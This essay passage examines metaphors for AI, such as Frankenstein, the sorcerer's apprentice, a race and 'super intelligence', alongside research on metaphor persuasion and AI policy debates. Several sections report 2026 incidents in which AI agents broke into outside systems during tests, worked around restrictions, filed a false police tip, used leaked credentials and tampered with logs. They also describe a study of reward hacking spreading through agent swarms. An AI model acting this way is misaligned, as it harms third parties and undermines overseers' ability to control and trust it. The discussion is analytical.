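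A second human professional would presumably not match the first every time either, so the right standard is below 100 per cent. It is still strange that a system can contribute to mathematics that no person had managed, yet fall short on more than half of a set of ordinary paid projects. A proof is either valid or not, which makes it easy to train on and check, whereas a client's brief leaves a lot unsaid, and the work may involve many files and a sense of what looks right.

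Good's definition gives one machine every ability, and most fictional machines are like that. Multivac and Skynet, for example, are always clever at everything. Readers who expect this kind of superiority may see the proofs and assume that the machine can also run a business, or see a botched freelance job and conclude that it can't be good at mathematics. Vinge's chimpanzee Norman, who combines enormous knowledge with a child's judgement, is a better guide than either machine. But Norman's weakness doesn't change during the story, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

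A system with uneven abilities could still improve itself, as Chalmers's version of Good's argument allows. It might speed up AI research a great deal while remaining mediocre at most other work, and none of the familiar stories prepares people for that.

### Models that attacked real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. The models had been assigned to attack systems, but they discounted evidence that these systems belonged to other people and carried on. In one case a model put a malicious package into a public software repository.

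Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and the pursuit of the task reckless. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which don't include a separate one that British government testers reported. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) describe similar events involving two rivals' models. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, says that a group of agents in an OpenAI test breached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

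The two most famous stories of a creation out of control are the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein, and the first fits these cases better. Like the apprentice's broom, the models kept doing what somebody had set them to do after it had become harmful. Resentment isn't needed to explain this, so people who search these incidents for the loneliness or anger of Frankenstein's creature will be looking for the wrong cause. They may also be wrongly reassured when they don't find it, since the outside companies suffered the same break-in either way.

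In two respects, though, the models were more like the creature, who reads, plans and improvises, than like the broom. They had evidence that their surroundings were real and gave it too little weight, whereas the broom cannot notice that the floor is wet. They also worked out their own methods instead of repeating a single task, as the broom does when it carries water.

Neither story has a counterpart to the false information that the testers supplied. A closer match is a skilled demolition crew that means no harm but has the wrong address. When the workers find furniture and family photographs in the house, they decide that the owner must have left them behind, and they start the machines. The comparison has the kind of link that Bartha asks for, because a strong push to finish a job makes people explain away signs that they should stop, and training that rewards finished tasks could plausibly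 do the same to a model. Research on the models would have to establish whether it did so here.

A second group of cases is harder to blame on a false briefing. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

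A system that works around a restriction is pursuing a subgoal that nobody asked for. That subgoal counts as the system's own aim in the limited sense that Hinton worries about, but it is still far from a lasting plan to gain power.

Incident reports are weak evidence of how common this behavior is, because they include only what somebody noticed and chose to publish. Police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. Olson (2026) mentions in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real harm. The four break-ins are therefore a small and unusual selection. The lack of concealment in those four cases is reassuring, but it can't show that models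 never hide what they do, because a well-hidden case would not have been reported.

### A crowd of copies

The golem of Chełm and Frankenstein's creature are each alone in their stories. Rabbi Elias had one golem to watch, and he could see it growing. By contrast, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000 in the month. Other software flags around 100,000 conversations a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

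Unlike Goethe's brooms, copies of an AI system don't all behave alike, which makes large numbers of them harder to think about. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) shows this in 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The experiments tested reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating also cheated on new tasks.

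Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. So a developer who tests one agent by itself and finds it honest may learn little about how thousands of copies will behave after release. Two copies of the same model can act quite differently within an hour because they have received different inputs.

Among the older stories, *R.U.R.* comes closest to this, since a scientist alters only some of the robots and the revolt spreads to the rest. A contagious disease or a workplace where everyone fiddles their expenses is a better comparison than a lone monster. But exposure to a weakened germ can make a person immune, whereas seeing a cheat fail did little to make Vaid's agents resistant to cheating. Employees who cheat also usually know that they could lose their jobs, and it is unclear what the equivalent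 threat would be for a copy that exists for one task.

Copying also affects how fast AI can improve AI. Olson describes a white paper whose signatories include Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist. It estimates that a developer whose models reached expert level in research could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. The paper lists reasons an explosion might not follow, such as shortages of computing power and slow training runs. Vaid's results suggest another difficulty. If the models learn from one another as readily as his agents did, a fake result that passes its check could spread among them before a person looks at it. A real discovery might spread just as fast, but Vaid tested only how cheating spreads.

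## What surveys and experiments show about people

Comparing AI to a golem or an atomic bomb affects the debate about AI only if it changes what people notice, want or understand. Psychologists have studied such effects mostly with other topics, and their best-known experiment is about crime.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Apart from one later verb that matched the metaphor, the reports were otherwise the same, including the crime figures. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Of those who had read about a beast, 74 per cent mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 per cent of those who had read about a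 virus. The others in each group mainly proposed reforms, such as better schools.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people what a city should do about a real wild beast or a real virus. All of them wanted to capture the beast and kill or cage it, or to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students apparently carried these remedies over to crime, but only 3 per cent identified the metaphor as an influence on their answer, and most credited the statistics. So people's explanations of their views are poor evidence of how a comparison affected them.

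In a second experiment, a single word was enough to shift readers' answers, with 71 per cent of "beast" readers and 54 per cent of "virus" readers favouring enforcement. But the word had to be in the report. When people instead supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, the two groups answered almost identically.

The metaphor also affected what people wanted to investigate. Given a choice of topics, 40 per cent of "beast" readers chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of "virus" readers. This difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people read what follows it. If that is right, an article about AI that opens with Frankenstein should influence readers more than one that ends with him.

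Comparisons for AI may still be weaker than those for crime, because people agree about what to do with a wild beast, while readers of *Frankenstein* have argued for two centuries about what Victor should have done with his creature.

The choice of topics measures attention, and the proposals for Addison measure attitude. Neither measures understanding, because the report on Addison didn't contain enough information to make any one policy correct.

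### A result that turned on one answer

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that metaphors still influenced people's reasoning when they chose from a list of policies instead of thinking of their own. Other researchers later had trouble reproducing this effect.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". Participants ranked five policies, and their score was the number of enforcement policies in their top two. The metaphor made no detectable difference in the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, where the average score was 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem.

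Reading about crime did seem to increase support for enforcement. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, support rose whichever version they read, from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans. Part of that rise may have come from a change in the question, since people first ranked policies for the country's top ten cities and later for one city where crime was rising fast.

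Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach, had changed in meaning. Earlier raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100), but new raters in 2014 placed it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform. They combined the relevant answers from the 1,026 Americans with answers from their own new experiment, and found that 34 per cent of "beast" readers and 30 per cent of "virus" readers put an enforcement policy first. Under the old way of counting, the same answers had suggested that the "virus" metaphor made people favour enforcement.

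The new ratings were a good reason to count that policy differently, but a finding is fragile if reclassifying one answer reverses it. A further experiment avoided the problem by offering 521 people only two policies, more street patrols or better school programmes. Patrols were supported by 61 per cent of "beast" readers and 53 per cent of "virus" readers. The effect size was 0.09, on a scale where researchers usually call 0.1 small.

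In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that one metaphor could shift opinion by more than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the later two-policy experiment, however, the gap between the parties was nearly three times as large as the gap between the metaphors, with 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats choosing patrols.

A German replication was largely inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 students and graduates and found the expected difference, but only with a one-sided test and after leaving out the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they handled those answers as the original experiment had, the difference was not statistically significant. Their sample was also too small to reliably detect an effect like the one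 from 2015, because they had planned it for a medium-sized effect.

Across the wider research on metaphor and persuasion, the average effect is small and results vary widely. Describing crime as a beast or a virus probably does change people's views, but only by a few percentage points. A shift of that size could decide a close vote, though it gives little reason to think that one mention of the Terminator in a headline turns readers against AI. These experiments do not show how hearing the same comparison for thirty years affects people.

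### What Americans compare AI with

The crime experiments chose the metaphors for their participants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, instead asked Americans for their own. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited about 1,000 people a month, in samples that matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. Technical problems cost them four months, which left twelve months of data. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like … because …", and this produced 11,790 usable answers. Cheng and colleagues used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors:

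| Share of answers | Metaphors |
|---|---|
| 10% each | tool, brain |
| 9% | search engine |
| 8% each | assistant, robot |
| 7% | computer |
| 5% each | library, a force that will shape the future |
| 4% each | genie, mirror, child |
| 3% each | synthesizer (something that combines ingredients, such as a painter), teacher |
| 2% each | friend, lifeform, animal, unexplored realm |
| 1% each | god, character from folklore |
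| 0.5% | thief |

Cheng and colleagues had no separate group for the golem, the atomic bomb or the steam engine, which writers on AI discuss at length. Some people mentioned the Terminator, and the researchers counted those answers under "robot". Most people named something they might use or talk to on an ordinary day.

Very few people described a mind superior to their own. The clearest case is the god group, with 141 answers, including one that said "It knows everything". The lifeform group, with 229, comes closest to self-improvement because it covers things that spread and grow, potentially beyond human control. One person compared AI to a tree of knowledge that keeps expanding. Together these two groups make up about 3 per cent of the answers. A child also learns and grows, but the people who chose it mostly meant something that others teach. None of the 20 groups is about a machine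 that designs a better machine.

This doesn't prove that Americans had never thought of the idea. The question was how AI works, so people were likely to describe the chatbot they knew rather than what AI might become. Software that sorts answers by similarity could also have put a few unusual ones into a larger group. The survey ended in August 2024, well before Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

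Metaphors such as teacher, friend, assistant, child, robot and god became more common during the survey. The computer, search engine, synthesizer and mirror became less common. Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score every answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent and average warmth by 41 per cent, while average competence fell by 8 per cent.

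Oddly, people's metaphors made AI sound less competent over time, even as it improved quickly. The scoring may partly explain this, because it measures words. An answer counts as human-like if "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" qualifies because "He is a teacher" sounds natural. But someone can call AI a teacher without believing that it has a mind. Similarly, a switch from "computer" to "friend" lowers the competence score even if the person thinks AI is as capable as ever. Either way, the metaphors people choose are a poor guide to how capable AI is.

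### Metaphors and trust

Cheng and colleagues also asked how much people trusted AI and whether they expected to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people already used AI explained 12 per cent of the differences in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors explained another 3 per cent, and then adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence a further 6 per cent. The figures for willingness to use AI were slightly lower. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a brain or a god trusted it more.

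The result for the god is surprising if one expects a superior mind to frighten people. Vinge used a godlike mind to mean one that humans could not predict. These respondents more often seem to have meant something that is always available and has all the answers, much like a very good search engine. Two people can use the same comparison and draw opposite conclusions, as one would expect from Bartha's demand for a stated link.

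None of this shows that metaphors cause trust. A person who has had good experiences with a chatbot may start calling it a friend and also start trusting it. Each participant answered only once, so the survey can't show whether the metaphor or the trust came first. The question order may also have affected the ratings, because everyone wrote a metaphor first, and somebody who had just typed "thief" may have felt obliged to report low trust.

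### Human-like words and alarming facts

An experiment can separate cause from effect because the researcher decides who reads what. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the common complaint that human-like language about AI misleads the public. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans without a background in computer science and kept 815 for the analysis after screening them, mostly with a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

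Four of the five groups read neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Hou and colleagues had edited these articles into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to the mechanisms behind them.

Hou and colleagues found that the wording hardly mattered. They compared 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. For 12 of them, the data were about four to nine times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had a meaningful one. The result for the other, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The 12 results are better evidence against a meaningful effect than a mere failure to find a difference, but the study covers only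 a single reading session.

The fifth group, of 97 people, read three articles about severe risks to society: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report on Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower than before on a five-point scale, while the other groups rated it slightly higher. Their confidence in safety testing also fell by 0.32 points.

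Hou and colleagues found no clear change in fear of losing control of AI among people who read about severe risks, but that result may be misleading because the questions after the reading were more extreme than those before it. For example, the earlier questions asked whether humans might rely on AI too much, and the later ones asked whether humans might be unable to turn it off. Probably for this reason, average agreement fell in all five groups. It fell by 0.14 of a point among those who had read about severe risks and by 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. The articles about severe risks may therefore have made people more worried about control than they would otherwise have been, but Hou and colleagues did not test that difference.

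The experiment also doesn't show which part of the articles changed people's minds. One passage compares the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons, but the articles also contain expert warnings and experimental results. To isolate the effect of the comparison, a researcher would have to give one group the same articles without it. For now, the best reading is that a few pages of alarming material can shift attitudes at least briefly, while replacing "think" with a more mechanical phrase has very little effect.

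Cheng and colleagues found that the metaphors Americans chose for AI became more human-like every few months. If the wording of articles has so little effect, the change may have come from people spending more time talking to chatbots that answer like a person.

### Headlines, films and legislators

Some critics of AI companies think that stories of human extinction distract the public from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 with three preregistered experiments on 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

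This is strong evidence that one fear about AI doesn't displace the other in an individual reader. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because Hoes and Gilardi measured the concern people reported, not how anyone divided limited time. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold a limited number of hearings.

Films are harder to study than headlines because their influence, if any, builds up over years. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen a greater number of frightening films about armed AI opposed these weapons more strongly.

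The films could be the cause, but people chose whether to watch *The Terminator* in 1984, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. People who already distrust military technology might enjoy films that confirm their view, or remember them better when surveyed. Opposing a particular weapon is also very different from holding a belief about self-improving AI.

In an experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators. Some emails offered a story about AI and others offered expert information. The stories engaged legislators about as well as the expert information did, even though the subject is technical.

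The legislators' study has an advantage over the surveys because it recorded what people did instead of relying on what they said about themselves. But opening a link shows attention at most. A legislator might read the story and reject its message, or have an assistant who opens every link. The study therefore doesn't show that stories persuade legislators as well as evidence does, and it gives even less reason to think that stories inform them equally well.

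### Understanding, the missing measurement

None of these studies measured whether a comparison helps people reason correctly about self-improving AI. Cheng and colleagues told participants that accuracy was not the point. Hou and colleagues asked about loss of control, jobs and responsibility, but not about AI that builds better AI. The closest they came to measuring understanding was the nine-question reading test on the articles, which they used to exclude people who had not read carefully. Someone can pass such a test by remembering the text and still draw a bad inference from it.

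Measuring people's attitudes toward AI doesn't show whether they understand it, because a person can hold a reasonable attitude for a bad reason. For example, someone who reads the story of the sorcerer's apprentice may become more cautious about AI. The caution may be wise, but the reader may now expect machines to multiply without improving. A survey of attitudes would record the caution but not the mistaken expectation.

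Researchers have already done better with electricity. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention that people reason differently about electricity depending on whether they picture it as flowing water or a teeming crowd. Problems about circuits have right answers, so experimenters can test which picture helps with which problem. Picturing water helped more with batteries, and picturing a crowd helped more with resistors.

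Some questions about self-improvement also have right answers, provided that the experimenter states the assumptions. If each improvement leads to another half as large, do the gains add up to an explosion? If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, how much faster does the job go? An experimenter could give one group the story of the brooms, another the chain reaction, a third the history of machine tools and a fourth no comparison, and then count the correct answers. The chain reaction would probably help most with the first question, and the history of machine tools with the second. The story of the brooms might lead to fewer correct answers than no comparison, because the brooms multiply without limit.

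## What comparisons have done in policy debates

In the crime experiments, a metaphor moved opinion by a few percentage points. It may have more effect in government, where officials can build lasting agencies and laws around a comparison. For over a decade, the US military spoke of the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports that Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks this language helped to justify the military's role in cybersecurity and the creation of US Cyber Command. The US would probably have created some military unit anyway, because foreign armies would have attacked its networks whatever people called them. But officials who thought of the internet as a leaky water system might have given more of the work to engineers.

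### From invention to the courtroom

Maas's *AI is Like…* collects 55 comparisons for AI and describes five stages at which a metaphor can affect what happens to a technology.

In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners against American ideas denounced cybernetics, the field Norbert Wiener founded, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to see computers only as "tools to think with". The scientists kept building computers, which the army wanted, but turned their research towards managing large systems instead of imitating human thought. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. By then the United States was four years into a $1 billion programme to build "machines that think".

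Metaphors influence who studies a technology's effects. People who compared software code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study how code affects society, much as they would study a statute.

At the third stage, a description can affect whether a problem gets onto the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines did well by emphasizing the injuries these weapons cause. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots", perhaps because a bullet causes the same wound whether a robot or a soldier fires it.

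Once lawmakers take up a problem, they can use a comparison to decide which existing rules to apply. If they treat AI systems as "products", they can apply current product safety laws. Maas objects that those laws don't address risks that arise during development. This gap is very large for self-improving AI, because a company can use a model to help build its successor before selling either one.

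The last stage is legislation and the courts, where lawyers routinely argue by analogy. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Others compared a generator to an art inspector who measures a picture in every possible way but keeps no copy. A judge who accepts the collage comparison is likely to find copying, while one who accepts the inspector comparison may find nothing unlawful. Chatbots raise a similar dispute under Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may share that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but may be liable if it writes its own material.

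These cases show that people used a comparison and that a matching decision followed, but they are weaker evidence that the comparison caused the decision. For example, the Soviet campaign also attacked genetics and linguistics, so politics might have held back research on thinking machines even if no philosopher had objected to the metaphor. The court cases are the most convincing because the lawyers openly ask the judge to choose between analogies.

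### Tool, weapon, species, electricity

Maas sorts his 55 comparisons by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what it does to the world. He also lists what each one emphasises to policymakers. The table's second column follows this list, where the new species appears as a "next evolutionary stage or successor", and the other columns extend it to what a government might do. The last column describes how each government might respond if a model broke into another company's servers during a test, as agents in an OpenAI test did to Hugging Face in 2026.

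| Comparison | What lawmakers think about | Law it suggests | Response to the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | reliability and engineering | product standards, liability for makers and users | find the person who was careless |
| Weapon | the laws of war, proliferation, terrorism | licences, export controls, treaties | ask who may hold such a model and why it wasn't locked up |
| New species | humanity's successors and what each side owes the other | a ban on creating it, or rights for it | contain it, or ask what it is entitled to |
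| Electricity | wide access, inequality, effects on every industry | safety codes for each industry, cheap supply | fix the wiring and keep the power on |

A comparison narrows the choice of remedies but doesn't settle it. Two people who agree that AI is a new species could still want opposite laws, since one may want to protect it and the other to prevent it. The four comparisons are also compatible with one another. After the Hugging Face break-in, a sensible government might look for carelessness, tighten access to the strongest models and fix the test setup in the same month.

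Even a law that avoids comparisons can go wrong by fixing its definition too early. Maas mentions American export rules from the 1990s, which set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as though computers would hardly change. A threshold for dangerous AI models could become outdated even sooner if each model helps improve the next.

### Whether a metaphor can be wrong

Maas writes that "in some sense" a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suitable for somebody's values or purpose. This is reasonable for a comparison that only directs attention. Readers know that a model is not literally a library, but calling it one may help them see how much human writing went into it.

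The claim fails when a comparison implies a prediction. Maas himself warns that an analogy can mislead by alleging characteristics that do not exist, and one of his cases shows how. In debates about publishing AI research that criminals could misuse, some people point to cybersecurity, where publishing a software flaw has usually helped defenders because they could then repair it. The comparison implies that openness will favour defenders in AI too. But criminals may use a new AI ability to exploit people's trust in a familiar voice, for example, and nobody can send out a repair for that. Whether openness helps defenders is a factual question that a choice of values cannot settle.

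In his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Donald Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. He said that the people who had warned "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming" were now saying that AI would kill everyone. He implied that the second warning would prove as false as the first. Borenstein (2026) checked the climate claim in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The warning came from a 2018 UN report, which said the world was about 12 years away from lasting warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The report did not say that everyone would die, and studies now project that the world will pass that level within a few years. Trump also said the planet had been cooling, but it had warmed by about 0.45°C in the past 12 years.

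So the comparison is based on a false account of its source. It would be weak even if the account were accurate, because a failed climate forecast is little evidence about computer science. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned about both climate change and AI, but many of the people who warn about AI are researchers and executives who build it, and they draw on different evidence.

The climate comparison might still count as suitable by Maas's standard, since it works very well for a president who doesn't want international regulation. Suitability therefore can't be the only standard. Maas offers policymakers a useful list of questions, such as which features a metaphor brings out, which it hides and what other metaphor they could have used. They should also ask what the comparison predicts and whether there is reason to believe the prediction.

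### The race to "super intelligence"

Trump's main announcement about AI that day was that US government documents would call it "super intelligence", because he thought the word "artificial" undersold the technology. "It sounds much better," he said, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026), and he hoped the rest of the world would follow. The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) could not find an official transcript that day and noted in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that news outlets' versions of Trump's words differ in places.

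If the name spread, "superintelligence" would cover spam filters too. Maas points out that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, even when experts use them differently. A future treaty against building superintelligence might then appear to ban software that millions of people already use, and its drafters would have to find another word for what they feared.

Trump gave AI the most alarming name in the field and then, oddly, offered reassurance. He said that every major technology brings challenges and that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He did accept some oversight. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the United States would watch AI through the Department of Justice, and The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) adds that law enforcement agencies would rein in the industry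 if needed. Prosecutors mostly act after somebody has broken a law, which may be enough for a faulty product but would be too late for a system that nobody could switch off.

Trump also described AI as a race, claiming a large lead over China and saying that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). The competition is real, and a small lead in self-improving AI could become a lasting one. Anyone who expects a rival to be reckless or cruel has a serious reason to want to finish first.

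But the race comparison also makes haste look wise by implying that second place is worth nothing. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, cites research from 2017 for the view that talk of a race puts speed ahead of safety and ethics. A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose a country values a safe victory at 100 and a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, at 0. If it hurries, it has a 20 per cent chance of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 70 per cent chance of finishing first. If it is careful, the chances are 5 and 30 per cent. When second place is worth nothing, hurrying has an expected value of 56 and being careful 28.5. When second place is worth 80, perhaps because medicines invented abroad also cure people at home, being careful has an expected value of about 82 and hurrying about 75. The two are equal when second place is worth about 65. The case for hurrying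 therefore depends heavily on how bad it would be to lose, and the slogan "whoever wins, wins" presupposes an answer without giving any argument for it.

The race comparison also assumes that the winner controls the prize. The country that wins the AI race may not control the machine it builds, if that machine lacks the docility that Good asked for. The comparison leaves little room, too, for a leader who asks everyone to slow down. Yet Xinhua notes that several American AI executives had recently called for a coordinated slowdown, citing self-improvement and loss of control. More than 20 countries, most of them European, had urged binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed them.

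Guterres also made comparisons. He told the same assembly that "killer robots must have no place in our future", and he asked the United States and China to talk as the United States and the Soviet Union had at the height of the Cold War. The computer scientist Henry Hoffmann complained to Borenstein that Guterres had turned the issue into a science-fiction film and Trump had made it a "nonissue". He thought both encouraged people to take sides when they should be discussing which mechanisms would control powerful systems.

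That judgment is fair to the killer robots, which have little to do with a system improving itself in a data centre, but less fair to the Cold War comparison. Guterres did propose a mechanism there, which was contact between rivals who share a danger. American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for AI concerns that week, before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, so talk of a race had not ruled out diplomacy.

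### The case against mythical language

Sinha, who edits and writes for Tech Policy Press, thinks that broken metaphors produce both utopian promises about AI and panic about rogue minds. Sinha traces the problem to the name "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy chose it in 1955 for a summer workshop's funding proposal, largely to distinguish his project from Wiener's cybernetics. Marvin Minsky, who also signed the proposal, later called "intelligence" a suitcase word because people pack so many different abilities into it.

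Sinha also objects to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations". The word suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly failed to, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same process of predicting likely text. A regulator who thinks of errors as passing lapses may trust the model too much between them. But we can't infer how much a system can do from the way it works. Language models also produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 by predicting text, with further training, and the proofs are correct.

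The argument is weaker for the Hugging Face break-in, because the reported events can alarm a reader without any comparison to mythology. Sinha dislikes reports of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency", but according to the same article, the agents got past internal barriers, used leaked credentials to enter live servers and tampered with logs.

The most political version of the criticism is James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He argues that executives who warn that AI could end humanity while they race to build it present themselves as reluctant guardians, a role that requires a great deal of capital and very little interference. Ordinary measures of profit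 seem petty for a company that claims to be making humanity's last invention, and a safety team that publishes papers on preventing extinction makes routine regulation look trivial. The race with China makes speed look patriotic, and each company can say that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first.

Meanwhile, O'Sullivan writes, attention drifts from people AI already harms. Handheld devices direct Amazon warehouse workers and time their movements. Content moderators, most of them in poorer countries, look at images of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. A legislature could act now to improve these people's treatment, without a theory of superintelligence. O'Sullivan suggests giving workers a say over the software that manages them, letting citizens' assemblies decide on uses such as facial recognition, and making developers prove a system is safe before they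 release it.

O'Sullivan's account of who gains is persuasive, and he concedes that abstract work on superintelligence clarified real questions of control. His evidence that the prophecy has shaped laws is weaker. He criticises a US executive order for placing its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines also count against the idea that talk of catastrophe distracts individual readers, though O'Sullivan is mostly concerned with institutions.

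Events since then have complicated his theory that companies talk about superintelligence to avoid regulation. In 2026 some of them asked for a coordinated slowdown, and the US government refused. Some executives may ask for rules they don't expect to get, or for rules that would hurt smaller competitors more. But a critic who sees self-interest both when companies resist regulation and when they request it learns nothing from what they do. Trump's speech fits one half of the theory well, since it gave the industry a grander name and no new duties. He also dismissed the warnings while using that name, which shows that the grand language doesn't depend on them.

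Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is more concerned with how such language affects people's idea of themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio why he called AI "superhuman" when it has no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence. She wanted him to admit that solving problems faster than a person is very different from being more than a person. Vallor agrees with Bengio that governments urgently need to control powerful and unreliable systems, but she thinks they can do so without using a word that makes the rest of human life look like slower calculation.

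Good's argument does not require a machine to be a better being than a nurse or a friend, and Vallor is right that no test score makes it one. His machine could be as "dark inside" as she believes AI to be. Her description of AI systems as answering the questions people choose to ask fits the chatbots of 2024 better than the agents of 2026, which have taken actions nobody requested.

### Whose interests a comparison serves

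A warning about AI can raise a developer's share price and still be correct, just as smoke alarm companies profit from people's fear of fire, which is a real danger. Knowing who gains from a claim can't replace checking it, but it is a good reason to check more carefully and to want evidence from somebody who doesn't gain.

It is often more useful to ask who gains from the remedy. An executive may say that superintelligence is dangerous and that his own company must therefore build it first. One can agree that it is dangerous without agreeing that his company must build it. O'Sullivan's argument is strongest here, because it explains why people should be wary when the person who describes a danger also offers to guard against it.

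People who play down superintelligence have interests too. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that the economist Glen Weyl, who works for Microsoft's research division, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as collective human systems. A large AI company might well prefer the public to see superintelligence as something old and familiar. That doesn't make Weyl wrong, any more than a developer's need for investment makes its warnings wrong. His comparison depends on how closely AI resembles institutions made of people, who can refuse to cooperate.

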